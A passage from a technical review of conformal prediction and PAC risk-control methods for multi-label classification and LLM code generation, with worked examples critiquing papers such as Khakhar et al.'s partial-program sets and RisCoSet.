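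However, a small change allows for several correct labels. The developer replaces "the true label is missing" with "every correct label is missing". This loss is monotone because a set that contains a correct label still contains it after more labels are added. Only the step of the algorithm that records a score changes. If the correct labels for a photograph score 0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the developer now records the highest, 0.31. The set misses every correct label exactly when the threshold is above 0.31, so the error budget, the sorting and the proof stay the same. If the user wants the set to contain all the correct labels, the developer records the lowest score, 0.04, instead.

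Even without this change, the single-label guarantee remains valid when other outputs are also correct. A set that contains the reference answer contains at least one correct answer, so the probability of missing every correct answer is at most the probability of missing the reference. The drawback is that the sets are larger. If the reference label in the example is the one scoring 0.04, the original algorithm counts any threshold above 0.04 as an error for this photograph, even though thresholds up to 0.31 would keep a correct answer in the set.

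The original single-label algorithm can also give a PAC guarantee on the missed share when the user wants every label. For each calibration input, the developer picks one true label at random and treats it as the only one. If the set omits one of three true labels, the chosen label is missing with probability 1/3, which is the missed share. The average error rate for the chosen labels is therefore the average missed share, and the binomial budget applies unchanged. This method ignores the other labels, so a bound for graded losses that uses all of them may allow a less conservative threshold.

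Bates and colleagues had already extended PAC guarantees to problems with several true labels in 2021. Xu and colleagues use a monotone loss, which counts an error only when the prediction set misses every correct output. They explicitly choose it over the false discovery rate, which they describe as a common target in standard multi-label problems. Their method differs from the original PAC algorithm because its partial programs are not nested, but this difference is unrelated to how many programs are correct.

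The criticism is stronger when the target is the false share. Changing the recorded score or picking a random true label doesn't help, and choosing the least conservative threshold that passes has no guarantee. The developer can instead scan thresholds in a fixed order or control the stricter any-false-item loss. In the example with labels a to c, the stricter loss would reject every set except the first, even with a generous limit on the false share.

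### Incomplete labels

All of these losses assume that the calibration data list every correct label, and the effect of missing labels depends on the loss. When a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle but the data record only the dog, a set containing only "bicycle" counts as having no correct label, and a set containing both counts as including a false one. In these cases the measured loss is too high, so the guarantee still holds but the threshold is more cautious than necessary. The loss for missing any true label can be measured too low, because a set containing only "dog" appears complete, and the true risk can then exceed the limit.

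The accuracy of the measured missed share depends on which labels people record. If they pick a label at random, the measured share is right on average, as explained above. If they tend to record the most obvious object, which is probably also the easiest for the model, the measured share is likely to be too low.

Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Least-Ambiguous Multi-Label Classifier*, study models trained with only one recorded label per example but calibrated on fully labelled data. For each class, they set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the model's scores on calibration examples where the class is present. They expect at least a fraction 1 − α of the predictions above the threshold to be correct.

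The calculation does not support the claim about correct predictions, because it ignores the scores of examples where the class is absent. It determines how many true labels the threshold keeps, but not how many false ones it also keeps. For example, if 10 of 1,000 photographs show a cat and α = 50%, the value in their experiments, about five of the ten cats will score above the threshold. If 20 of the other 990 photographs do too, only five of 25 "cat" predictions are correct, or 20% instead of the expected 50%. Their method did well on measures of how highly the model ranks the true labels, which do not test the claim.

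### Several labels from language models

In *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025) use a language model to identify forms of toxicity in Wikipedia comments. This is a multi-label problem because one comment can be both a threat and an insult. They treat each label as a separate yes/no question and calibrate the answer with conformal prediction. For "threat", the output can be "yes", "no", both or neither, and they treat "neither" as a decision to abstain.

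If each label is treated as a separate question, every question has exactly one correct answer, so single-label methods apply directly and the loss is monotone. The prediction sets reportedly kept their coverage. But the guarantee covers only one label at a time. With six labels and a 10% error rate for each, the chance of at least one error on a comment is about 47% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 60% if they are not. Abstentions also use up part of the permitted error rate, because an empty set never contains the correct answer.

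Rare labels are a further difficulty. If only 1% of comments contain threats, a tool that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but misses every threat. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry adjust their thresholds to allow for unequal label frequencies. A developer mainly concerned about missed threats could instead control the error rate on threatening comments alone, but would need enough of them in the calibration set.

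The false share appears in work on longer text. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions about images. The method splits each answer into separate claims, removes those with low scores, and limits the share of false claims among those that remain. Removing a true claim can raise this share, so the loss is not monotone. The method tests each threshold separately, with α and δ at 10%, and picks the least conservative one that passes. To account for the number of thresholds, it weakens the guarantee from at most 10% false claims to at most 17%. Scanning a fixed list from the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure would have kept the limit at 10%, though it might have removed more claims.

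When a tool gives one answer or none, the corresponding measure is the error rate among answered questions. It resembles the false share, but is calculated over all the questions together instead of within each answer. If a tool answers five questions in order from most to least confident, and its answers are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, its error rate after each answer is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

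*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) rewrites this ratio as an average, which is easier to calibrate. With α at 15%, each wrong answer counts as 0.85, each right answer as −0.15, and each declined question as 0. The average is zero or less exactly when at most 15% of the given answers are wrong. For example, three wrong answers and 17 right ones add up to zero. The loss is still not monotone, because raising the confidence threshold adds 0.15 to the total for each right answer the tool drops and subtracts 0.85 for each wrong one.

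Lin and Dong choose a threshold only if the average is acceptable there and at every stricter threshold, with a small margin for sampling error. They tested the method with two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the method answered 46.2% of the questions, and 14.3% of those answers were wrong on average. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it answered 58.7%, and 13.8% of those answers were wrong on average.

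These answer rates were 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than those of a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. Part of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee, because Lin and Dong control the error rate only in the limit of large samples, whereas the Hoeffding method is designed to control it with high probability for the actual sample size. The gap would probably also have been smaller in a comparison with the tighter binomial test.

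## PAC prediction sets for generated code

The loss counts an error when the prediction set contains no correct program. This loss is monotone, so the original PAC algorithm works for generated code as long as the sets are nested. Khakhar and colleagues build nested sets of programs and write them in a form short enough to read, but keeping the sets nested sometimes means removing more code than necessary.

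A plain list of candidate programs would quickly become too long. If three names in a function are uncertain and each has ten options, the list needs 1,000 programs that differ only in those names. A partial program covers them all by showing the function once, with a hole for each uncertain name.

The earlier *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Grammformer, a model that completes C# and Python code and leaves holes where it is uncertain. Its completions were 10–50% more accurate than those of ordinary generative models, but it offered no guarantee about the code around the holes. Khakhar and colleagues instead let an existing model write a complete program, then cut holes in it, using calibration to decide how much to cut.

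### Holes in a syntax tree

A *syntax tree* shows how the parts of a program fit together. Take a three-line program that adds a delivery charge of 5 to orders below 50:

```
total = price * quantity
if total < 50:
    total = total + 5
```

Slightly simplified, its tree has 15 nodes, shown here with each node's parts indented below it:

```
program
    assignment
        total
        price * quantity
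            price
            quantity
    if
        total < 50
            total
            50
        assignment
            total
            total + 5
                total
                5
```

A hole, written `??`, replaces one node and everything below it. Replacing the node `50` gives `if total < ??:`, and replacing the comparison gives `if ??:`. Replacing the if-statement leaves the first line followed by a hole. The method cannot replace just `total <`, because no node covers exactly that code. Users therefore don't see unmatched brackets or half-finished expressions.

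A hole can hold code of any length, so a set with even one hole may contain infinitely many programs. Khakhar and colleagues therefore measure a set's size by the share of the tree's nodes they removed, not by the number of programs. For example, cutting the comparison removes 3 of 15 nodes, or 20%. Replacing the whole tree with a hole gives the set of all programs, so the method always has a safe fallback.

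### Choosing what to cut

The method tries to remove the parts of the code the model was least sure of. Each leaf of the tree (a node with nothing below it) has an *uncertainty*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The setting λ caps the total uncertainty of the leaves that remain. A smaller λ is safer but removes more of the code.

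Suppose the model gave the number 50 a probability of 30%, the number 5 a probability of 50%, `quantity` a probability of 90%, and everything else a probability of nearly 100%. The uncertainties are 1.20, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to 2.0.

| Budget λ | Cut with one hole | Cut with two holes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | the number 50 (1 node) | the number 50 (1 node) |
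| 0.5 | the if-statement (9 nodes) | the numbers 50 and 5 (2 nodes) |

At a budget of 0.5, both doubtful numbers must be removed. The smallest subtree that contains both is the whole if-statement, so a tool limited to one hole has to remove all of it. Two holes remove less code, but a developer may still want to limit the number of holes, because a program with many small holes is hard to read.

The method finds the cuts with an *integer program*, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Here they are yes/no choices. For every node and every budget on a list fixed in advance, the solver decides whether to remove the node and whether to put a hole there. It minimizes the number of removed nodes, added up over all the budgets, subject to these conditions:

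- Removing a node also removes everything below it, and a node can disappear only as part of a hole.
- Each partial program has at most m holes, where the developer chooses m.
- The remaining leaves have a total uncertainty within the budget.
- Any node that remains at one budget also remains at every larger budget.

The last condition makes the sets nested, because adding code to a partial program can only rule out ways of completing it. (The formula printed in the paper has the indices the other way round. Read literally, it would lead to the same cuts at nearly every budget. The paper's text gives the direction described here.)

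If the model's probabilities were exactly right, a developer could choose the budget without calibration. A remaining uncertainty of 0.16 would mean that everything outside the holes was right about 85% of the time. But the probabilities may be wrong, and the sum assumes that each leaf depends only on the nodes above it, whereas a language model usually bases each token on all the earlier ones. Khakhar and colleagues therefore treat the sum as a heuristic. A poor score leads to larger cuts but does not affect the guarantee.

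Because the budget limits total uncertainty, long programs tend to lose more code. Ten leaves with a probability of 99% each have a total uncertainty of 0.1, and a hundred such leaves have a total of 1.0. With a budget of 0.5, only the short program stays whole. This is reasonable, since a longer program has more places to go wrong.

### Why nested partial programs have a score

The algorithm of Park and colleagues needs a score for every possible output. The model's probability for a whole program can't serve as this score, because the set of programs above a given probability does not generally match the set of completions of any partial program. But nesting guarantees that a suitable score exists, and the proof by Khakhar and colleagues shows how to construct it.

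A program's score is the largest budget at which the partial program can still be completed to produce it. In the example with one hole, the delivery program with 50 changed to 100 has a score of 1, because filling the hole can produce it at budgets of 0.5 and 1, but there is no hole at 2.5. A version that also changes the charge from 5 to 8 has a score of 0.5, because only the larger hole at that budget can hold both changes. The set at a budget of 1 consists of exactly the programs that score at least 1.

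If the budget can be any number, the match may fail at the few values where the cuts change. Khakhar and colleagues avoid those values by lowering the chosen budget slightly, which can only make the set larger.

The developer can calibrate in the usual way because the scores exist, even if nobody computes them. They choose the largest λ that gives at most k errors on the calibration set, where k is the error budget of Park and colleagues. An error is a request whose partial program cannot be completed into the correct program.

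For each new request, the tool has to solve the same integer program for the whole list of budgets, because the cuts at the chosen budget can depend on those at the others. It shows the user only one of the results.

### What nesting costs

Suppose a tree has a root and two subtrees. Subtree A has 3 nodes and an uncertainty of 2, and subtree B has 5 nodes and an uncertainty of 3. The tool may make one hole. For simplicity, assume it can cut only A, B or the whole nine-node tree.

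Without the nesting condition, the smallest cut that meets a budget of 3 removes A. Under a budget of 2, removing A isn't enough because it leaves an uncertainty of 3, so the tool has to remove B instead. As in the earlier example of a function call with two arguments, neither prediction set contains the other, so no single score can describe both. If the model's mistake is in A, the cut made under the stricter budget leaves it in place.

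With the nesting condition, the tool must either cut B at both budgets (10 nodes in total) or cut A at the larger budget and the whole tree at the smaller one (12 nodes). The solver returns the first option.

| Budget | Nesting required | Cut | Nodes removed | Mistake in A | Mistake in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | no | A | 3 | removed | kept |
| 2 | no | B | 5 | kept | removed |
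| 3 | yes | B | 5 | kept | removed |
| 2 | yes | B | 5 | kept | removed |

Nesting therefore removes two extra nodes at a budget of 3. This has some benefit, because B is the more uncertain subtree and cutting it is more likely to remove a mistake. With fewer errors at each budget, calibration may be able to choose a larger budget. The net effect of nesting depends on how the extra removals and any increase in budget balance across many programs, which a single tree can't show.

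Adding budgets to the list can also make the output at an existing budget less useful. Suppose the developer adds budgets of 3.5 and 4, and cutting A would satisfy both. Cutting B at all four budgets now removes 20 nodes in total. Cutting A at the three larger budgets and the whole tree at the smallest removes 18, so the solver switches to this option. At a budget of 2, the user now sees only a hole instead of everything except B. Khakhar and colleagues used budgets 0.01 apart and found that the results were not very sensitive to this choice, but they warn that too many budgets can make the method more conservative. The error budget k does not depend on how many settings the developer compares, so the effect in this example may be the reason.

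Zhang and colleagues, who share a senior author with this work, measured more directly how nesting affects set size. They compared their scan, which allows sets that are not nested, with a baseline adapted from Khakhar and colleagues. Both methods counted errors against a single correct answer. In the main test, which used the questions about years mentioned earlier, the scan gave smaller sets at almost every combination of settings, and the gap was large when a set could have two or four intervals. They report similar trends for Python programs written by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. These results suggest that requiring nested sets still makes them larger after calibration, though perhaps by less when a set may have only one interval or one hole.

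### Results with PICARD and Codex

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on two systems from 2021. For SQL, the standard language for database queries, they used PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021), which is designed to stop language models from writing invalid code. At each step, it rejects any token that the rules of the language do not allow. They applied it to T5, a Google language model, using Spider, a collection of questions about databases with matching SQL queries.

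For Python they used Codex, a GPT model that Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained on public code from GitHub (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Codex received a problem statement and the first few lines of a solution, and had to write the rest. The problems came from the APPS and HumanEval collections.

The greedy baseline also produces nested partial programs, but it chooses the cuts one at a time. At each step it removes the node whose removal lowers uncertainty most per node lost. The comparison therefore tests the value of planning all the cuts together, not the effect of nesting. The table gives approximate results for α = 15% and δ = 1%.

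| | SQL (PICARD) | Python (Codex) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First guess matches the reference program | 70% | 74% |
| Nodes removed with the integer program | 45% | 55% |
| Nodes removed with the greedy baseline | 55% | 65% |

Both methods met the 85% coverage target for both languages. Coverage was somewhat above the target because the error budget includes a margin. With 1,000 calibration examples, for instance, these values of α and δ allow an error rate of only about 12% on the calibration set.

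In one SQL example, the language model should have counted the car models made in the United States, but its query left out the table of car models. The partial program kept the count and the country, and had two holes where the query joins tables. Filling those holes with more code than the tool removed adds the missing table.

Removing almost half of each query on average is a large loss for an increase in coverage from 70% to 85%. The tool can't identify which guesses are wrong, so it also removes code from many that are right. Khakhar and colleagues attribute much of the removal to errors by the underlying models. Codex matched the reference slightly more often than PICARD but lost more of its code, so its uncertainties were probably less reliable indicators of where its mistakes were. These percentages describe early models, and a more accurate model should need less code removed for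 the same target.

Khakhar and colleagues found that the number of holes made little difference and that one was usually enough. They take this as a sign that most errors are confined to one part of a program, but say the explanation needs more analysis. They did not test whether programmers find partial programs useful, and suggest user studies to compare them with other ways of presenting a prediction set.

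The SQL results are harder to interpret because the language model had trained on Spider, and Khakhar and colleagues didn't say which 7,000 Spider examples they used to construct the prediction sets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Spider* lists exactly 7,000 training examples and 1,034 validation examples. If the calibration examples came from the training data, the model was probably more accurate on them than it would be on new questions, and the chosen budget would be too optimistic for real use. However, a match rate of 70% looks more like performance on unseen questions. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, evaluated 21 systems on the validation examples and found accuracies from below 40% to above 70%.

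### Why correctness meant matching one program

During calibration, the method has to decide whether the holes in a partial program can be filled to give a correct program. Khakhar and colleagues do this by comparing syntax trees. If every node outside the holes also appears in the tree of the reference program, the prediction set contains that program. Running tests would not check this directly, because a program with holes does not run and there are too many completions to test them all.

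This comparison is fast and needs only one correct program per request, which Spider provides. It also fitted common practice, since researchers at the time mostly evaluated code generators by how closely the output matched a reference solution, according to Chen and colleagues. Chen's group argued for unit tests instead, because matching rejects working programs that differ from the reference. Their HumanEval benchmark, released with Codex, averages 7.7 tests per problem.

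A correct program can fail to match the reference because of a variable name. Suppose the reference for the delivery program is identical except that it calls the variable `cost` instead of `total`. The model's program works, but four leaves in different parts of the tree don't match. If only one hole is allowed, it must replace the whole program to cover all four. At any other setting, calibration counts the correct program as an error.

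A SQL example from Khakhar and colleagues has a similar problem. The model's query uses the year 2013 where the reference has 2014, and it groups concerts by the stadium number in the concert table instead of the one in the stadium table. The query joins the tables on that number, so both groupings give the same result. Only the year changes the answer, but the partial program has a hole in each place. With a limit of one hole, the tool would have had to remove a much larger part of the query to cover both differences.

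Zhong and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake happens on Spider. The official metric at the time split each query into clauses and checked whether both queries had the same set of clauses. After corrections to make the comparison fair, it rejected correct queries 2.5% of the time on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It also ignored table names, so it would probably have accepted the stadium grouping. A comparison of full syntax trees is stricter about table names and may reject more correct queries.

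No algorithm can decide in general whether two SQL queries always give the same result. Zhong and colleagues approximate this check by running both queries on a small collection of databases, chosen to expose differences between the reference query and slightly altered versions of it. They inspected 100 cases where their method disagreed with the official metric, and their method was right in all of them. A developer could use a check like this to collect several correct queries for each calibration request, much as Xu and colleagues later did for Python.

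Relying on one reference may also weaken the argument for partial programs over lists of complete ones. Khakhar and colleagues found that adding the model's next most likely guesses raised coverage only slightly, and gave this as a reason to use holes. Chen and colleagues had found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample, and 70.2% when only one of 100 samples had to pass the tests. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the number of attempts and how much of the program the model had to write. But a list whose second program works but doesn't match the reference gets no credit under the tree comparison, so lists may be a better alternative than Khakhar and colleagues' results for PICARD and Codex suggest.

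## Learn Then Test for generated code

The PAC method of Khakhar and colleagues accepts only one reference program per request and requires nested sets. Xu and colleagues drop both restrictions in RisCoSet, which calibrates the same kind of partial program with Learn Then Test. RisCoSet removes less code than the PAC method, but the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from Learn Then Test. At strict error limits, RisCoSet still replaces most of each program with holes.

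### How RisCoSet works

The developer starts with calibration tasks that have a reference solution and test cases.

1. For each task, the language model writes m extra programs (20 by default). The developer runs the tests on them and adds those that pass to the list of correct programs, next to the reference solution.
2. A solver takes the program that the tool would show the user and finds the smallest cut that leaves a total uncertainty of at most λ. It handles each λ separately, so the resulting sets need not be nested. By default the cut is a single hole.
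3. At each λ, a task counts as an error if no program on its list can be made by filling the hole.
4. The developer turns the number of errors k on the n tasks into a p-value, e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).
5. Fixed sequence testing starts at λ = 0, where a hole replaces the whole program, and moves up in steps of 0.02. It stops at the first p-value above δ, and the tool uses the last λ that passed.

Suppose there are 250 calibration tasks, α and δ are both 10%, and the error counts at seven increasing values of λ are 0, 9, 14, 13, 16, 17 and 15. The p-value is 0.084 for 16 errors, which passes, and 0.14 for 17, which fails. The tool therefore stops at the sixth value and uses the fifth. It never tests the seventh, although 15 errors would have passed. The count can drop from 14 to 13 because the sets are not nested.

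The extra programs deal with the problem from the last section, where a working program uses the variable name `total` and the reference uses `cost`. If one of the 20 extra programs also uses `total` and passes the tests, it goes on the list and the error disappears.

All test runs happen during calibration. For a new request, the tool generates one program and solves the cutting problem only at the chosen λ, whereas the PAC method solves it for a list of budgets.

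### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested RisCoSet on Python problems from HumanEval (164 problems), a cleaned-up version of MBPP (nearly 500) and the introductory part of APPS (1,000). Three open-weight models generated the programs: DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, set δ to 10%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. They compared RisCoSet with the PAC method of Khakhar and colleagues and its greedy variant.

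The models date from 2024 or earlier and the benchmarks from 2021, so the figures are useful for comparing the methods but do not describe current code generators. A model that fails on well under 10% of such problems would need no holes for α = 10%.

Average coverage was above the target in all the main experiments. At α = 15%, RisCoSet reduced code removal by 24.5% on MBPP and 20.3% on APPS compared with the better competitor. Xu and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. If the competitor removed 60% of the code, a 24.5% reduction would mean that RisCoSet removed 35.5% in the first case and about 45% in the second.

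They also tested 1, 5, 20 and 80 extra programs per task. More programs meant less removal, because a longer list of correct programs gives fewer errors at each λ and lets the scan go further. The gains were small beyond five, roughly as expected if most tasks are fairly easy for the model. For example, if each program has a 60% chance of passing the tests, one attempt adds a correct program on 60% of tasks, and five attempts add at least one on 99%.

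The next table compares corrections for multiple testing on MBPP at α = 10%.

| Correction | Nodes removed | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 87.9% | 94.7% |
| Holm | 87.0% | 94.4% |
| Fixed sequence testing | 82.3% | 92.1% |

Fixed sequence testing does best, as expected when the developer knows in advance which settings are safe, but it still removes more than four fifths of the code.

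Allowing more holes made the results worse. At any given λ, a solver that may use two holes never has to remove more code than a solver limited to one, so the extra removal must come from the smaller λ that calibration has to select. Xu and colleagues suggest that if the model's probabilities are unreliable, several small holes can leave mistakes in the code between them, whereas one large hole tends to cover a mistake along with the code around it.

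### Two changes at once

RisCoSet differs from the PAC baseline in two main ways. Its sets need not be nested, and it accepts several correct programs. Xu and colleagues credit both changes for the improvement. They describe the baselines as "sample-free", so the PAC baseline evidently did not get the extra correct programs. A fair test of the two changes would compare four versions, one for each combination of nested or non-nested sets with one or several correct programs.

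| | Reference program only | Reference plus sampled programs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nested sets | PAC baseline | not tested |
| Sets need not be nested | not tested (one extra program comes close) | RisCoSet |

The missing version in the top row would be easy to build, because the loss is still monotone when any of several correct outputs is acceptable (see the section on multi-label problems). The developer could give the PAC baseline the longer lists of correct programs and leave its cuts and error budget unchanged. If removal then fell nearly to RisCoSet's level, the improvement would have little to do with nesting or Learn Then Test.

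Other work suggests that both changes help. Zhang and colleagues compared nested and non-nested sets on problems with a single correct answer, and the non-nested sets were usually smaller. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) provides evidence on the effect of the labels. Its tool returns either a whole program or "I don't know", and limits the error rate among the programs it returns. One version was calibrated by comparing programs with the reference solution, and another by running tests. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the version that used the reference returned programs for fewer than 1% of questions on each of four datasets. The version that ran tests returned programs for 16% of questions on HumanEval, 34% on APPS, and more than 99% on both MBPP and Mercury, another set of coding problems.

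This exaggerates what extra labels would do for partial programs, because a partial program has to match the reference only outside its holes, not everywhere as a whole program does. Jeong and colleagues also counted a program as correct if it passed about 65% of its tests. Still, the contrast is so large that the extra correct programs may well account for much of RisCoSet's advantage.

The two methods also search for cuts differently, because the PAC baseline must find the cuts for all its budgets together. Xu and colleagues gave their solver 24 seconds for each problem. If the baseline had the same limit, it was at a disadvantage.

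Only one of the two main changes, dropping the nesting condition, requires the scan from Learn Then Test. Zhang and colleagues had already used this scan for PAC prediction sets.

### Faulty programs that pass the tests

Sampling more programs raises the chance that a faulty one passes the tests and joins the list of correct programs. A partial program that can only be completed into faulty ones may then count as a success, and the coverage figures cannot show this error.

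MBPP has only three tests per problem. Suppose that on a task the model cannot solve, each attempt has a 2% chance of passing all three by luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one faulty program gets onto the list is about 10% with five attempts, 33% with 20 and 80% with 80. Sampling more programs could therefore reduce removal partly by accepting faulty ones. Measured coverage would stay high because the evaluation uses the same tests to judge correctness.

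Jeong and colleagues address this weakness with *fuzzing*, a technique from computer security that runs a program on many automatically varied inputs. They fuzz the reference solution and record its outputs, which gives at least 600 tests for each problem. RisCoSet could use such tests during calibration without any other change.

### The cost of the factor e

The factor e in the p-value of step 4 is unnecessary when every loss is 0 or 1 (see the first section). Bates and colleagues had already noted that the exact binomial formula for such losses is the Bentkus bound "improved by a factor of e". Farzaneh and Simeone also give the p-value without this factor.

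The proof by Xu and colleagues shows that the factor is unnecessary. They show that a setting whose true risk is too high passes with probability at most δ/e, which is 3.7% when δ is 10%, and note that this is below the δ they need. Without the factor, the same argument gives a bound of exactly δ.

The table shows the effect at the sizes of their calibration sets, for α = δ = 10% and a single starting point.

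| Dataset | Calibration tasks | Errors allowed with e | Errors allowed without e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 82 | 3 (3.7%) | 4 (4.9%) |
| MBPP | about 250 | 16 (6.4%) | 18 (7.2%) |
| APPS | 500 | 37 (7.4%) | 40 (8.0%) |

The factor also raises the smallest usable calibration set from 22 tasks to 32. With several starting points the limits are lower still.

The PAC baseline's error budget does not contain this factor, so on MBPP the baseline could make 18 errors and RisCoSet only 16. RisCoSet still removed less code, even though its test was stricter. Without the factor, it would probably remove slightly less, and the guarantee would still hold. The factor has the largest effect on small calibration sets.

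### Skipping some of the test runs

Running tests on every extra program can take a lot of computation. With 80 programs for each of 250 tasks, that means running 20,000 programs. Xu and colleagues therefore offer *selective execution*, which tests only the programs for which the model's confidence appears low and assumes that the others are correct.

The idea comes from *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, in which Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) describe a way to label large datasets cheaply. An AI model labels the examples where its uncertainty is below a threshold, and a human expert labels the rest. To choose the threshold, they get expert labels for a small random sample and use them to compute an upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that would be mislabeled at each threshold. They then pick a threshold just low enough to keep this bound within the error they allow.

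In RisCoSet, the tests take the place of the expert. The developer runs a random 10% of the programs and uses the results to find an uncertainty threshold below which programs don't need to be tested. The label error ε is the highest share of all the sampled programs that may be wrongly assumed correct.

This step, which labels the calibration data, depends on monotonicity, even though the method was designed to avoid relying on it for the prediction sets. Xu and colleagues prove their bound for a single threshold fixed in advance and then apply it to the one they select from the data. The proof by Candès and colleagues covers the selected threshold. Raising the threshold only adds programs that skip the tests, so the number of wrong labels cannot fall, and a bound that holds for each threshold separately is enough.

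The results for MBPP, with α = 10% and 80 extra programs per task, were as follows.

| Label error allowed (ε) | Programs not run | Coverage promised | Coverage measured | Nodes removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12.0% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 29.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 20% | 57.6% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% |

Selective execution takes less time and removes less code, but the guaranteed coverage also falls from row to row of the table because the permitted risk is now α + ε(1 − α) instead of α. With α and ε both at 10%, the permitted risk is 19%. A developer who ran all the tests and set α to 19% would also remove much less code than at 10%. The table doesn't include this comparison, so it is unclear whether skipping tests has any benefit or drawback beyond the weaker guarantee.

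The saving in the first row is small partly because the bound is loose. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality with 99% confidence, which adds about 3.6 percentage points to the error rate measured on a sample of 2,000 programs. To stay below 5%, the threshold can let through wrong labels on only about 1.4% of the sample. Each label is either right or wrong, so the exact binomial bound would also work, and it would allow nearly 4%.

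A more serious problem is that the proof of the weaker guarantee assumes each program labelled correct falls inside the prediction set independently and with the same probability p. Under this assumption, if a task has ten such programs, the chance that the set contains none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰. If one of the ten is wrongly labelled, the chance that the set contains none of the other nine is only slightly higher, at (1 − p)⁹. The formula for the permitted risk comes from comparing these two probabilities.

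Programs for the same task are far from independent, because a model's attempts often share most of their code. A program fits a partial program if it matches the code the tool kept outside the hole. If that code contains a mistake, the set excludes every correct program but includes faulty ones with the same mistake.

The proof also assumes that, for every task, at most a share ε of the labels is wrong. The method of Candès and colleagues limits only the average over the whole collection, so wrong labels can be concentrated where they do most harm. Suppose there are 250 tasks with 80 programs each, and the model's attempts are all wrong on 87 of the tasks (35%). On each of these 87 tasks, a single copy of the program that the tool would show the user skips the tests and counts as correct. Only 87 of the 20,000 labels (0.4%) are then wrong. If the model's first programs are right on the other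 tasks and match programs on their lists, calibration finds no errors even when nothing is removed. The tool then shows every program whole and is wrong 35% of the time, although the promised limit with ε at 5% was 14.5%.

This is a worst case, and measured coverage stayed above the promised level in all four rows. But it is plausible, because the programs that skip the tests are those the model is confident about, and the tool is also least likely to cut holes in those programs. A confident mistake could pass both checks undetected. Until there is a proof without the independence assumption, it seems safer to run all the tests and sample fewer programs. Sampling five extra programs instead of 80 avoids 94% of the test runs, and Xu and colleagues found that samples beyond the first five helped only a little.

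### What a mostly empty program is worth

RisCoSet removes an average of 82.3% of the nodes on MBPP when it uses fixed sequence testing with α = 10%. In the 15-node delivery program from the last section, replacing the if-statement with a single hole removes nine nodes, or 60%, and the next larger cut removes the whole program. To average 82% with these two cuts, the tool would have to replace the whole program with a hole more than half of the time.

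A program that is only a hole always counts as a success, so readers need to consider the guarantee together with how much code remains. One way to do this is to compare the method with a tool that has no information about where the mistakes are.

Suppose the tool always uses the setting from the last row of the selective execution table, which removes 3.4% of the code and has 66.5% coverage. For a randomly chosen share of tasks, it discards the program and returns only a hole. Removal and coverage both rise linearly with that share, so we can calculate how much code this random tool must remove to match the coverage in the other rows.

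| Coverage | Removed by RisCoSet | Removed by the random tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74.1% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| 82.9% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| 88.5% | 71.8% | 66.8% |

RisCoSet does no better than discarding whole programs at random. The version with full test runs does not look better either, since it removed 82.3% for a coverage of 92.1%, while random discarding would remove about 77% for the same coverage, assuming both experiments used the same model. This calculation is not in the paper and covers only one dataset. Averages over 100 splits may also hide a somewhat better balance at individual settings. But selective execution affects only which λ the tool chooses, so it cannot explain the result. The likely cause is that the model's token probabilities locate mistakes poorly on these problems.

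The same check applies to the earlier results of Khakhar and colleagues. For SQL, random replacement would have to remove half of the code to raise coverage from 70% to 85%. Their method removed about 45%, so it found some of the mistakes. For Python, random replacement would have to remove about 42% to raise coverage from 74% to 85%, but their method removed about 55%. Its coverage was somewhat above 85%, which explains at least part of the difference.

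*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with RisCoSet, provides more direct evidence about token probabilities. It also uses Learn Then Test, but to decide whether the model should attempt a task. Its method, CodeRefuser, has the model write 64 programs and 64 tests. It groups programs that give the same outputs on every test and refuses the task if no group is large enough. It also discards tests on which the programs crash or disagree too much, since such tests often contain invalid inputs.

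On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a risk limit of 20%, CodeRefuser had to refuse about 30% of tasks. A version whose score used the model's token probabilities instead of agreement between programs had to refuse more than 80%. Both used the same statistical framework, so the difference comes from the score.

The 80% figure does not fit the paper's definition of risk, under which a refused task has zero risk. Refusing 80% of tasks at random would keep the average risk below 20% even if the model failed every task it accepted. Zhou and colleagues may have measured risk only among accepted tasks. They also state that the guarantee holds for each task, whereas Learn Then Test limits only the average risk over tasks.

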